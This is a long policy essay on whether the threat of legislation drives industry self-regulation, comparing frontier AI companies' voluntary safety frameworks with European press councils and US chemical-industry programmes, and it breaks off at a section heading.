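# Self-regulation under the threat of law in the press and in frontier AI

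## Voluntary safety frameworks and the forms regulation can take

Industries often regulate themselves because they expect the state to do it if they do not. In Western Europe, publishers and journalists set up press councils, which use a code of ethics to judge complaints, often to head off a press law. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also been writing rules for themselves. They publish safety frameworks, which state what dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Most AI risk management remains voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

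Two separate causal claims link these frameworks to the prospect of regulation. The first is that the threat of law sustains self-regulation. On this view, a company pays for tests and safeguards because it believes a legislature would otherwise impose something more expensive, and it cuts back when it stops believing this. The second is that self-regulation weakens the threat, because legislators who see an industry policing itself move on to other issues and voters stop asking them for a bill.

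Both claims can be true of the same industry. Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and the industry thinks it has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected cost is 50. A voluntary code costs 20 and lowers the chance to 10%. With the code, the expected cost is 30 (20 for the code and a tenth of 100 for the law), so the industry adopts it. If the industry then thinks the threat would stay at 10% without the code, dropping the code cuts its expected cost from 30 to 10, and self-regulation has weakened the threat that sustained it. If the industry thinks the chance would return to 50% once the code lapsed, the code is still worth keeping. The code's survival therefore depends heavily on whether legislators keep watching an industry that has satisfied them for now.

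In this example the industry acts only because it believes that acting will make a law less likely, but it could be wrong. Companies might adopt a code to stop a bill that passes anyway, or adopt one for other reasons (reputation, pressure from staff, real worry about the harm) and stop the bill unintentionally. The claim that the threat of law sustains self-regulation therefore needs different evidence from the claim that self-regulation prevents law. If developers tighten their frameworks whenever a bill advances and loosen them when it fails, that supports the first claim, but it doesn't show whether the frameworks reduced votes for the bill.

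### Self-regulation, co-regulation and statutory regulation

Self-regulation means rules that an industry or company sets, applies and pays for itself, without being required to by law. In the United States, for example, the film studios' trade association runs the system that rates films by age, and cinemas agree to turn away children who are too young. No law requires either to do so.

Statutory regulation means rules that a legislature makes or authorises and the state enforces. The minimum age for buying alcohol is an example. A shop cannot opt out of it, and a shop that ignores it risks being fined or losing its licence.

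In co-regulation, the industry writes or applies the rules, and a statute recognises, rewards or enforces them. Britain regulates video games this way. The games industry created the age-rating system, but a shop that sells a game rated 18 to a child of 15 breaks the law.

Forestalling occurs when voluntary action reduces the demand for a law. Economists often call this "preemption", which causes confusion in American AI policy, where the word refers to federal law displacing state law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts that the US government has said it wants a federal framework that would preempt a patchwork of state AI laws. A developer that lobbies for such a statute is asking Congress to legislate, while one that publishes a safety framework in the hope that Congress will leave the subject alone is trying to forestall legislation.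 The same company can do both in the same year.

Voluntary practice may also lower what a law requires, even when it does not stop the law from passing. Among the state bills that CSIS compared, the most demanding failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

### What a safety framework contains

The first framework appeared in September 2023. Anthropic wrote it with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, later generalised the structure as "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. Karnofsky argued for them partly on diplomatic grounds, since people who disagree about whether catastrophe is near can still agree on what a company should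 do if a particular capability turns up. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary adoption would produce a prototype for later regulation. Such a prototype could undermine efforts to forestall a law through self-regulation, because a legislature with a tried text to copy may find it easier to pass one.

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) as a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. Its central table lists four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the institutions relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research.

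The lowest weapons threshold covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. The research threshold is more exact. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years of progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. At double the speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

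Anthropic says the science does not yet allow it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report gives the covered models' results on capability tests and on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It also describes the safeguards in place and the risk that remains after them, and Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

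Anthropic lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold. The first is what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. For the lowest weapons threshold, this means filters that screen for dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. The second is what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it is often more demanding. For novel weapons, it would probably include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

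The "then" in this framework thus depends partly on what rivals do, as an appendix makes explicit. If Anthropic has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly says that some of its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats this as a coordination problem common to frontier companies. This dependence on rivals is also a common argument for statutory regulation, which binds competitors too. Anthropic accepts the argument up to a point, writing that the best way to carry out its industry-wide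 recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers.

For now, Anthropic decides how to handle a model's risks, and no regulator or reviewer can veto its decision. Its experts draft the Risk Report. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to do about the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees with power to appoint directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreements, and roughly once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

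OpenAI's version stays closer to Karnofsky's formula. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. The Critical condition was met for the first time on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that it therefore needed stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. An if-then commitment can clearly constrain a company, but the same company measures the model and can amend the rule.

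### Who has a framework, and what stands behind it

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The practice began with one company in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names the twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Their frameworks differ a good deal. All describe safeguards on deployment and some kind of accountability, but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, on which the whole design depends. Eight state conditions for halting development. By mid-2026 five of the largest developers had published fuller versions, though Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

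Research on voluntary programmes separates breadth, the share of an industry that joins, from depth, how far members go beyond what the law requires. The METR figures bear mostly on depth. Breadth can be measured using the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. All twenty promised to publish a framework, but eight had not done so, by the count that Zhang and colleagues use. Six of the eight, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no such document by the time of *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), while IBM and Samsung had published documents that did not address severe frontier risks. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published a framework, although both had signed more general Chinese safety commitments in December 2024.

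Company frameworks and joint pledges such as the Seoul text are both self-regulation, but a failure to deliver on a joint pledge is easier to see. A developer can revise its own framework whenever its board agrees, while a joint pledge has fixed wording and listed signatories, and governments have received it. The Seoul signatories even undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. No law enforces this undertaking or the pledges that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and 2026. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the 2026 pledge as a path toward a self-regulation standard.

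A code backed by statute is co-regulation, even if its text closely resembles that of a voluntary code. Developers may choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but those whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk must meet the Act's obligations either way. Signing is one accepted way to show that they do. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though it leaves much of the content to them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which companies design the risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. Anthropic now keeps its voluntary policy separate from the documents it writes to comply with laws of this kind. A count of published frameworks taken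 after January 2026 therefore mixes voluntary commitments with legal requirements.

### Press councils as a comparison

A press council is a self-regulatory body for journalism. It adopts a code of ethics, or relies on an accepted international one, and anyone who thinks a newspaper or broadcaster has breached the code can complain. A panel, which in many countries includes journalists, publishers and members of the public, then gives a judgment. The council publishes the judgment and asks the outlet to publish it too, but cannot fine anyone. The Alliance of Independent Press Councils of Europe (AIPCE) calls these judgments moral statements and attributes their influence to the councils' independence, representativeness and transparency.

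Press councils are a useful comparison mainly because they are much older than AI safety frameworks, which have existed for about three years. Over several decades, European governments have repeatedly threatened press laws and shelved them, so researchers can compare what councils did when a law looked likely with what they did when it did not. Self-regulation in the press may also have a cause other than the threat of law. The AIPCE says councils choose it because government regulation of journalism would go against the freedom of the press, and people who believe that have a reason to keep a council going after the threat has passed.

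A press council judges other people's conduct, whereas an AI developer applies its safety framework to itself. The AI industry may soon have something closer to a council. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model is FINRA, the body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. But FINRA works under a statute. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules. The three AI companies intend to run their body without government oversight, which would make it more like a press council than like FINRA.

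## How a credible threat of law produces self-regulation

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the prospect that the state will intervene in a private negotiation. Hierarchy here means the power to impose a decision, by statute or order, on people who have not agreed to it. Kazama, a policy scholar at Doshisha University in Japan, traces the phrase to works that the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf published in 1993 and 1997.

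Organisations seem to coordinate more than markets, communities or chains of command can explain. Scharpf (1993), in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, attributes this to the setting in which they negotiate. Two ministries may bargain as equals, for example, but both know that the cabinet can overrule them. Negotiators within such a hierarchy, or within a lasting network of cooperation, find more solutions that raise total welfare and push fewer costs onto outsiders.

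Later writers applied the idea to industries that regulate themselves. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, explains that the threat of intervention gives a company a reason to make an agreement and then to keep it. Even a company with no duty to serve the public may prefer a voluntary deal to an imposed one. Trade associations can rarely punish a member that signs a code and ignores it, so without an outside threat each member has a reason to leave compliance to the others.

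A credible threat of law gives an industry more reason to regulate itself, but a government that can easily legislate has less reason to share control with the industry. A weak government would like the industry's help but cannot credibly threaten it with legislation. Börzel concludes that self-regulation is most likely to emerge in strong liberal democracies, where it is least needed.

*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examines two European industries that adopted voluntary environmental measures, paper and PVC (a plastic common in pipes and window frames). According to Héritier and Lehmkuhl's summary in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, both industries acted because the European Commission might otherwise legislate. The PVC makers faced a possible new law, and the paper makers a stricter version of an existing one. Campaigns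 by environmental groups mattered only for PVC.

The threat did less to make the measures work. The Commission neither monitored the two industries closely nor punished failure. The PVC measures were ineffective, while the paper industry's worked well because the market strongly rewarded them. A threat of law can therefore be enough to get a code written, but its results may still depend on other factors, such as market rewards.

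### How much restraint a threat can buy

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned the idea into an economic model in which the amount of self-regulation depends on how much it costs the public to demand a law. In their example, firms first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers, who buy the firms' product but dislike the pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory standard on top of the voluntary cut. The firms then produce and compete.

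Organising is expensive for consumers, who have to learn how the pollution affects them and which policies would help, then agree on a strategy. Firms are fewer and know their own costs, so Maxwell and colleagues set the firms' organising costs at zero in the 1998 working paper behind the article. Both sides also pay for lobbying. A cut in pollution is therefore worth less to consumers if they have to win it through politics than if firms make it voluntarily, so firms can keep them out of politics by offering a somewhat smaller cut than a law would require.

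Economists had already studied how an established company deters a new competitor, usually by making entry less profitable. Maxwell and colleagues point out that voluntary cuts in pollution work differently, because they make consumers better off whether or not those consumers campaign. The cuts deter a campaign because consumers gain more from them by staying out of politics than by entering it.

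The following illustration simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public. A campaign for it would cost *k* and succeed with probability *q*. Firms have adopted restraint worth *r* to the public, which stays in place if the campaign fails. If the public campaigns, it can expect 100*q* + (1 − *q*)*r* − *k*. If it stays quiet, it gets *r*. Staying quiet is therefore at least as good when

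*r* ≥ 100 − *k*/*q*.

If the right-hand side is negative, firms don't need to offer anything. With *k* = 30, firms must offer restraint worth 70 to keep the public quiet if a campaign is certain to succeed, and 40 if it has an even chance. At a 30% chance, a campaign would bring in 30 on average and cost 30, so the public stays quiet even if firms do nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call consumers in this position "blockaded".

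Firms restrain themselves only if doing so costs them less than the law they expect. Suppose the law would cost them 100, and each unit of restraint costs them exactly what it is worth to the public.

| Cost of a campaign | Chance of success | Restraint needed (and its cost to firms) | Expected cost to firms if the public campaigns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 70 | 100 | Firms restrain themselves |
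| 30 | 50% | 40 | 50 | Firms restrain themselves |
| 30 | 30% | 0 | 30 | Neither side acts |
| 20 | 50% | 60 | 50 | Firms do nothing and the public campaigns |

The bottom row shows that a threat can be too strong to produce self-regulation. When campaigning gets cheaper, the public asks for more before it will stay quiet, and here it asks for more than the firms expect to lose. They take their chances with the legislature instead. (If fighting the campaign cost the firms another 15 in lobbying, they would face an expected loss of 65 and would pay the 60 after all.)

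Maxwell and colleagues conclude from this that government subsidies for consumer groups may prompt an inactive industry to regulate itself. But they warn that if the subsidy makes campaigning too easy, firms may give up on voluntary measures and both sides may end up worse off, as happens in the table. When a campaign costs 30 and has an even chance of success, the public gets restraint worth 40, which costs the firms 40. When it costs 20, the public can expect only 30 (half of 100, less 20), and the firms expect to lose 50.

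The table treats the industry as one firm. When companies act separately, each would prefer its rivals to pay for keeping the law away. Maxwell and colleagues show that some restraint survives, because a company will contribute if its own share determines whether there is a campaign. They also show that companies acting separately cannot prevent some laws that they could prevent together. They therefore argue that antitrust law should let companies agree on pollution cuts, although it rightly stops them agreeing on prices.

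### When forestalling leaves everyone better off

In the second row of the table, both the public and the firms are better off when the industry forestalls a law by restraining itself. If the firms did nothing, the public would campaign and could expect 20 (half of 100, less 30 for the campaign). With the restraint, the public gets 40, and the firms lose 40 instead of 50. Both sides gain because there is no campaign, and because the restraint is certain while the law might not pass.

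Maxwell and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Voluntary cuts make consumers less keen to lobby and firms keener to resist, so the compulsory part of any later standard shrinks. It shrinks by less than the voluntary cut, however, so the total cut is larger. Consumers who campaign are therefore better off if firms have already made some cuts. If they prefer not to campaign after those cuts, they must be better off still.

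The proof requires that lobbying by one side has little effect on how much the other side gains from lobbying a bit more. If the effect were large, voluntary cuts might weaken the consumers' position so much that they settled for less than they could have won by fighting at the start. Maxwell and colleagues say there is no reason in principle to expect the effect to be positive rather than negative, and they do not measure its size.

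Maxwell and colleagues also assume that consumers can see what firms have done, and that a voluntary cut is binding. A firm might make a cut binding by building it into its production equipment, or by selling an environmental group the legal right to dictate how it logs a forest. They note that a cut that isn't binding has no strategic effect in their model. A safety framework that a developer's board can amend is much easier to undo than a new production line, and outsiders have more trouble judging how much it achieves.

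Finally, the result compares forestalling with the law the public would probably have got, which may be a poor one. Consumers are numerous and each hopes the others will do the lobbying, so the political contest produces less pollution control than would be best for society. Voluntary cuts may come closer to that level or fall even further short of it. An industry's code could therefore leave everyone better off than a political fight would and still be much too weak.

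### The parts of a credible threat

The probability *q* in the illustration combines several things that can change separately. Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe legislative threats as a matter of probability, and companies respond to how likely legislators are to act and what they would do. Credibility can usefully be divided into legal power, political will, a specific proposal, a deadline and the ability to renew the threat.

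Legal power comes first because a government cannot usefully threaten to do something it has no authority to do. If a constitution forbids the licensing of newspapers, for instance, no minister can usefully threaten to license them. Börzel adds practical capacity, meaning money, staff and the ability to get several ministries to work together.

Political will is less stable. Börzel observes that companies doubt a government will act when majorities are unstable and governments change often, and that a government finds costly changes harder to make when many other bodies can block them. An industry can also benefit from divisions within a government. In the PVC and paper cases, the Commission's environment department wanted legislation but its enterprise department preferred self-regulation, which made the threat of legislation less believable.

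A specific proposal helps an industry work out how much restraint it needs to show to avoid legislation. In the illustration, firms can calculate that restraint worth 40 is enough only because they know the law is worth 100. If legislators merely say that "something must be done", a company may do too little to satisfy them, or wait to find out what they mean. A published bill also removes one source of delay, because it has already been drafted.

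A deadline sets the day when legislators will compare what the industry promised with what it did. Without one, an industry can spend years drafting its code. Maxwell and colleagues note that "voluntary" environmental agreements in Europe are often signed documents, with a clear threat of regulation if the promised reductions do not happen.

Legislators must also be able to renew the threat after the industry has responded, and one way is to grant permissions that expire. When the European Union delegated the writing of detailed securities rules to the Commission and expert committees, the European Parliament insisted on a time limit for the Commission's powers so that it could review them before renewal. That limit applied to public officials, but a legislature could also put an expiry date on an exemption for an industry that regulates itself.

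A credible threat alone does not guarantee a good result, as a dispute over shipping containers shows. In *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Meyer (2012) studied an attempt to agree on a standard container for transport within Europe. The international container fits badly with European pallets, and each branch of the transport industry had developed its own alternative. In the mid-1990s, companies that combine road and rail transport began designing a common container, and by May 1997 they had agreed on its main features. It could hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the equivalent international container.

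In 2003 the Commission proposed to recognise the design as an official European standard. Using it would remain voluntary, but the Commission hinted at further legislation if the industry failed to adopt a single standard. It did not say what the legislation would contain, and rumours spread that the new law might offer tax breaks, reserve some EU funding for companies using the standard, or force other containers off the market after a few years. Companies took the threat seriously because the Commission had wide powers over transport and its transport department had a reputation for imposing laws on the industry.

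The private negotiations then began to fail. Meyer argues that the threat exposed them to political contestation and made it even harder for the industry to reach decisions. This makes sense because road hauliers preferred light containers, while ship and canal operators wanted stackable ones. A company that disliked an optional standard could use something else, but it had good reason to fight a standard that might become compulsory.

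Meyer's case shows a limit of the theory, but the threat in it was unusual. The Commission was offering to enforce the industry's own rules, whereas Maxwell and colleagues model a threat to impose stricter ones. Members of an industry share an interest in avoiding a law that would hurt them all, but they have much less common interest in avoiding one that would only make some of them adopt the technology of others.

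### Delay, and what happens once the threat passes

If firms can withdraw their restraint, it may not outlast the threat that produced it. Suppose a campaign costs 30 and its chance of success falls from 50% to 30%, perhaps because an election has changed the legislature or the scandal behind the campaign has faded. The restraint needed to prevent a campaign then falls from 40 to zero. The firms can save 40 by dropping their code, even though the harm may be as bad as before.

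Companies may keep up their restraint for other reasons. Once a factory has installed cleaner equipment, for example, removing it may save very little. Restraint that depends mainly on continuing effort, such as testing every new product or investigating every complaint, is easier to cut back gradually. The public can also reduce the risk of a lapse by keeping its campaign organisation going, since a second campaign then costs less than the first.

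A public that foresees the lapse will value the offer less. If it expects a code to last half as long as a statute, restraint that would have been worth 40 over the full period is worth only 20, which is no longer enough to keep the public from pressing for a law. Firms that can bind themselves are therefore better able to forestall a law, even though they give up the freedom to cut back later.

Self-regulation can also cause delay, even when firms eventually keep their promises. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models firms, activists and a regulator in a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that another will give way first. A regulator who waits may get voluntary action without having to write and enforce rules, and a firm that waits may avoid both voluntary action and regulation. Egorov and Harstad find that the possibility of self-regulation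 saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

Whether the saving is worth the delay depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime. If making and enforcing a rule would cost 20 and the problem causes 8 in damage a year, a voluntary solution that takes two years longer than the rule still saves 4 overall, while one that takes three years longer loses 4.

Egorov and Harstad also find that whether activism helps or hurts firms depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and the possibility of a boycott helps activists and hurts firms. That possibility benefits firms and hurts activists when a regulator is active, because firms then regulate themselves to forestall public rules. A company facing a serious prospect of law may therefore welcome a voluntary process that it would have resisted if boycotts were the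 only danger.

### Evidence from the chemical industry

Much of the statistical evidence comes from American factories, because since 1987 federal law has required many of them to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues looked at 17 chemicals whose releases, they say, were then unregulated. Total releases of the 17 fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. To test whether the threat of law contributed to this fall, they compared US states in each of those years by the weight of chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped from the seven main industries responsible.

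They measured the threat by counting members of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, reasoning that a state with many members already has an organisation ready to campaign. Membership averaged 2.2 per thousand residents and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. They replaced the actual figures with a statistical estimate of membership, based partly on education and voting, because people who care about the environment may also choose to live in cleaner states, which would produce the same pattern without any threat.

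States with higher estimated membership had lower releases. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate about 5% below the average, after allowing for income, population and other differences. The general downward trend was larger, about 9% of the average rate per year. The result supports the theory, but differences in membership leave most of the national decline unexplained. The correction for where people live is also imperfect, because better-educated states may have newer factories for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

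The reporting law may explain part of the trend. It made campaigning easier everywhere by publishing what each factory released, and in the model, firms respond to that change. Release rates converged across all states except Montana. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the public there was still blockaded, noting that a single copper company had once dominated the state's politics. There are no figures from before 1987, so nobody can compare the trend with releases before the law.

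In February 1991 the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut the same 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. It offered good publicity and some technical help, but imposed no penalties. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other reported chemicals. Companies may have read the request as a sign of regulation to come, as Maxwell and colleagues propose, but they may also have wanted the publicity.

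This ambiguity allows for the main rival explanation, that companies regulate themselves because they share an interest in public trust. Most people cannot tell one chemical company from another, so an accident at one plant damages them all, and a joint programme can be worth paying for even without a threat of legislation. According to research that Maxwell and colleagues cite, companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day their chemical releases first became public, and those with the largest losses later cut their releases more than others in their industry. Investors might have been worrying about new laws, or about trouble with customers, neighbours and lawsuits, and members of environmental groups can cause any of these problems.

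When a bill fails while the public remains angry, companies should relax their self-regulation if the threat of law drives it, and continue if public trust does. This is hard to test because scandals tend to produce bills and distrust at the same time. The European comparison by Héritier and Eckert helps a little, since it found a legislative threat behind both industries' measures but an important role for campaigners in only one.

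Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's best-known voluntary programme, fits either explanation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes on matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. The disaster had damaged the industry's reputation and increased the pressure for new laws, including one that required companies to report their toxic releases.

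King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used those reports to compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for plant size and the kind of chemicals they made. After the programme began, members improved no faster than the others, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox attributed the failure to the lack of explicit penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

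Their result shows that joining a programme is a poor measure of restraint. It does not refute the claim that threats produce restraint, because companies outside the programme faced many of the same possible laws and also cut their releases. In the model, consumers respond to actual cuts in pollution, but real legislators may see only that an industry has a code. A weak code could then forestall a law while requiring very little of anyone in the industry. At least one member, Union Carbide, reportedly used Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. Survey experiments test more directly whether voluntary action reduces public support for legislation.

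In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it.

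This evidence concerns a law already in force, so it bears only indirectly on threats to pass a new one. Still, it suggests that more pressure doesn't always produce better self-regulation. Close monitoring helped, but an explicit threat when companies made their commitments seems to have brought in some that mainly wanted to escape punishment. Those companies are the most likely to stop trying when the danger passes. A legislature that relies on a voluntary code would need to keep checking what companies do after they sign it, and self-regulation was supposed to save that administrative work.

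## Press councils founded under threat of legislation

European press councils allow a much longer test than the American chemical data, which cover only a few years. In *Regulating the Press*, written for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, Fielden (2012) compared councils in several countries and found that a proposal for statutory regulation is commonly the decisive trigger for founding or reforming a council.

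Publishers and journalists may have good reasons to want a press council but do nothing until a minister proposes a law, so the threat explains the timing but may not be their only reason for founding one. *Media responsibility and ethics in a changing media environment* (Ariev, 2015), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, gives five reasons why the media industry supports self-regulation. The first is to forestall state regulation. The others are to win the public's trust, offer a quick and cheap way to complain, gain some protection in court, and defend press freedom in political debate. Ariev takes the list from a 2008 guidebook and does not count cases, so the list adds informed opinion to Fielden's finding but no new evidence.

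### Sweden, Germany, Finland and Denmark

Sweden's press council, the oldest of these, is an exception to this pattern. The industry set it up in 1916 to settle its own internal disputes. The threat of legislation came half a century later and led to a reform in 1969, which gave the public an ombudsman to complain to. A council that settles internal disputes is useful to the industry whether or not a law is coming, but an industry has less reason to volunteer to answer to outsiders, because doing so brings criticism and expense.

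Germany fits better. The federal government drafted a press law in 1952, and publishers and journalists founded the German Press Council in 1956. The law never passed, but the council was not the only reason, because the draft had already stalled for four years when the council began. The early council also did rather little to restrain newspapers. *International Comparators*, a chapter in the 2012 report of Britain's Leveson Inquiry into the press, dates the council's first code of standards to 1973, 17 years after its founding. All 28 council members came from publishers' associations and journalists' unions, and none represented readers.

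In Finland, publishers and journalists set up the Council for Mass Media in 1968, as a privacy law approached. The timing supports Fielden's argument, but it can't show how much the law mattered compared with the other reasons Ariev lists. The council later took on broadcasting and online journalism, and it accepts complaints from anyone, including people the coverage did not mention. By 2012 the state was paying about 30% of its budget.

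Denmark's first press council, founded in 1964, was voluntary, and it too had causes other than a threatened statute. In 1991 parliament passed the Media Liability Act, which created a new council by law. The Danish case is therefore evidence against the idea that a voluntary council permanently prevents legislation. The Act came 27 years after the first council, but nobody can say whether that council delayed it.

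Proposed laws preceded the founding of the German and Finnish councils and the reform of the Swedish one, but they do not explain how the Swedish and Danish councils began. It is fair to say that councils are "commonly" founded under threat of legislation. However, the evidence for these four countries is mostly about timing, and politicians complain about the press so often that some proposal to regulate it probably came in the few years before any council's founding. Stronger evidence would show publishers responding to a particular threat, and the Irish case comes closest to this.

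### The Irish bargain

Ireland considered press regulation three times, under different amounts of pressure. In the 1980s, trade unions called for a press council in the hope of more favourable coverage during a period of strikes. Newspapers would not take the initiative. Governments disliked the press but would not legislate, because they knew statutory controls would make relations worse, according to John Horgan's 2009 article *Press Regulation in Ireland*. Horgan, a former journalist and politician, had become Ireland's first press ombudsman in 2007.

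The second attempt came in 1996, when a government commission on the newspaper industry recommended an ombudsman. It thought a full council would be unnecessary in such a small country. No action followed.

In 2002 the justice minister, Michael McDowell, appointed an expert group, which in 2003 recommended a statutory press council. This time the industry set up a steering committee that included all the major newspaper groups, among them British companies with Irish editions. The committee designed a council independent of the government and, in its daily work, of the industry. The Press Council of Ireland and its ombudsman came into being in 2007.

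Publishers also wanted the government to reform Irish defamation law, which dated from 1961. They had long asked for changes, and Ireland's Law Reform Commission had recommended many of the same ones in 1991, without result. The council's later chair, Daithí O'Ceallaigh, described the eventual agreement to the Leveson Inquiry as "a win-win solution". The government would enact at least some of the defamation reforms, and the industry would pay for an independent council on terms the government could broadly accept. The government also dropped its proposal for a statutory regulator.

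Horgan gave evidence to the inquiry in July 2012. Lord Justice Leveson, who chaired it, asked whether the threat of statutory regulation had been behind the Irish agreement, and whether the press therefore had to come up with something less severe than the regulation it was threatened with. Horgan agreed absolutely with both. He added, based on his contacts with other European councils, that the threat "has been the engine which has generated or promoted" successful press councils in quite a few countries. He contrasted the 1996 recommendation, which had no threat behind it, with the "real and present danger" that followed.

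This is good evidence about motive, since Horgan knew the people involved and had no obvious reason to make the industry look reluctant. But he had not taken part in the negotiations and had heard about them from Thomas Mitchell, the council's first chair. He had also explained the council differently before. In his 2009 article, he wrote that publishers acted first, offering self-regulation because governments had shown so little interest in defamation reform. He did not mention a threatened statute. A month before the hearing, in *Ireland's Press Ombudsman, John Horgan, on accountability, regulation and redress* (2012), he called the recent creation of press councils a clear response to public demand for accountability.

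These accounts are compatible. A distrustful public makes a press law more popular, which strengthens the minister's bargaining position, and publishers who want a favour from the same minister have a second reason to negotiate. The Irish case does not let us separate the effect of the threat from that of the favour. In the illustration in the previous section, firms refused to adopt restraint that would cost them 60 because they expected to lose only 50 by fighting. If the government had also offered them a reform worth 15, the net cost of restraint would have fallen to 45 and they would have accepted. Both the threat and the reform would have been necessary for that result.

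At the end of the hearing, a lawyer for the inquiry asked Horgan whether Ireland could have achieved everything without a statute. Horgan asked whether he meant a statute or the threat of one, and the lawyer answered "Yes." Horgan said that it probably could have, but that it would have taken much longer and might have been less satisfactory. The Irish Times' *Irish press council's autonomy vital, Leveson told* (2012) took him to be talking about the threat. But he immediately went on to praise the incentives in the Defamation Act, so he may have meant the statute. If the newspaper was right, Horgan thought the threat mainly sped up changes that Ireland could probably have made without it.

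The threat of legislation does seem to have helped discourage publishers from leaving the burden of self-regulation to their competitors. Horgan told the Leveson Inquiry that some British-owned titles at first feared statutory recognition of the council would lead to further state control. They joined partly because they changed their minds and partly because the council would have been largely pointless without them. If they had stayed out, he said, the government might have been less willing to withdraw its proposal, although he could not know what it was thinking. A publisher that stayed out therefore risked legislation that would apply to it too.

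### Rewarding membership and compelling it

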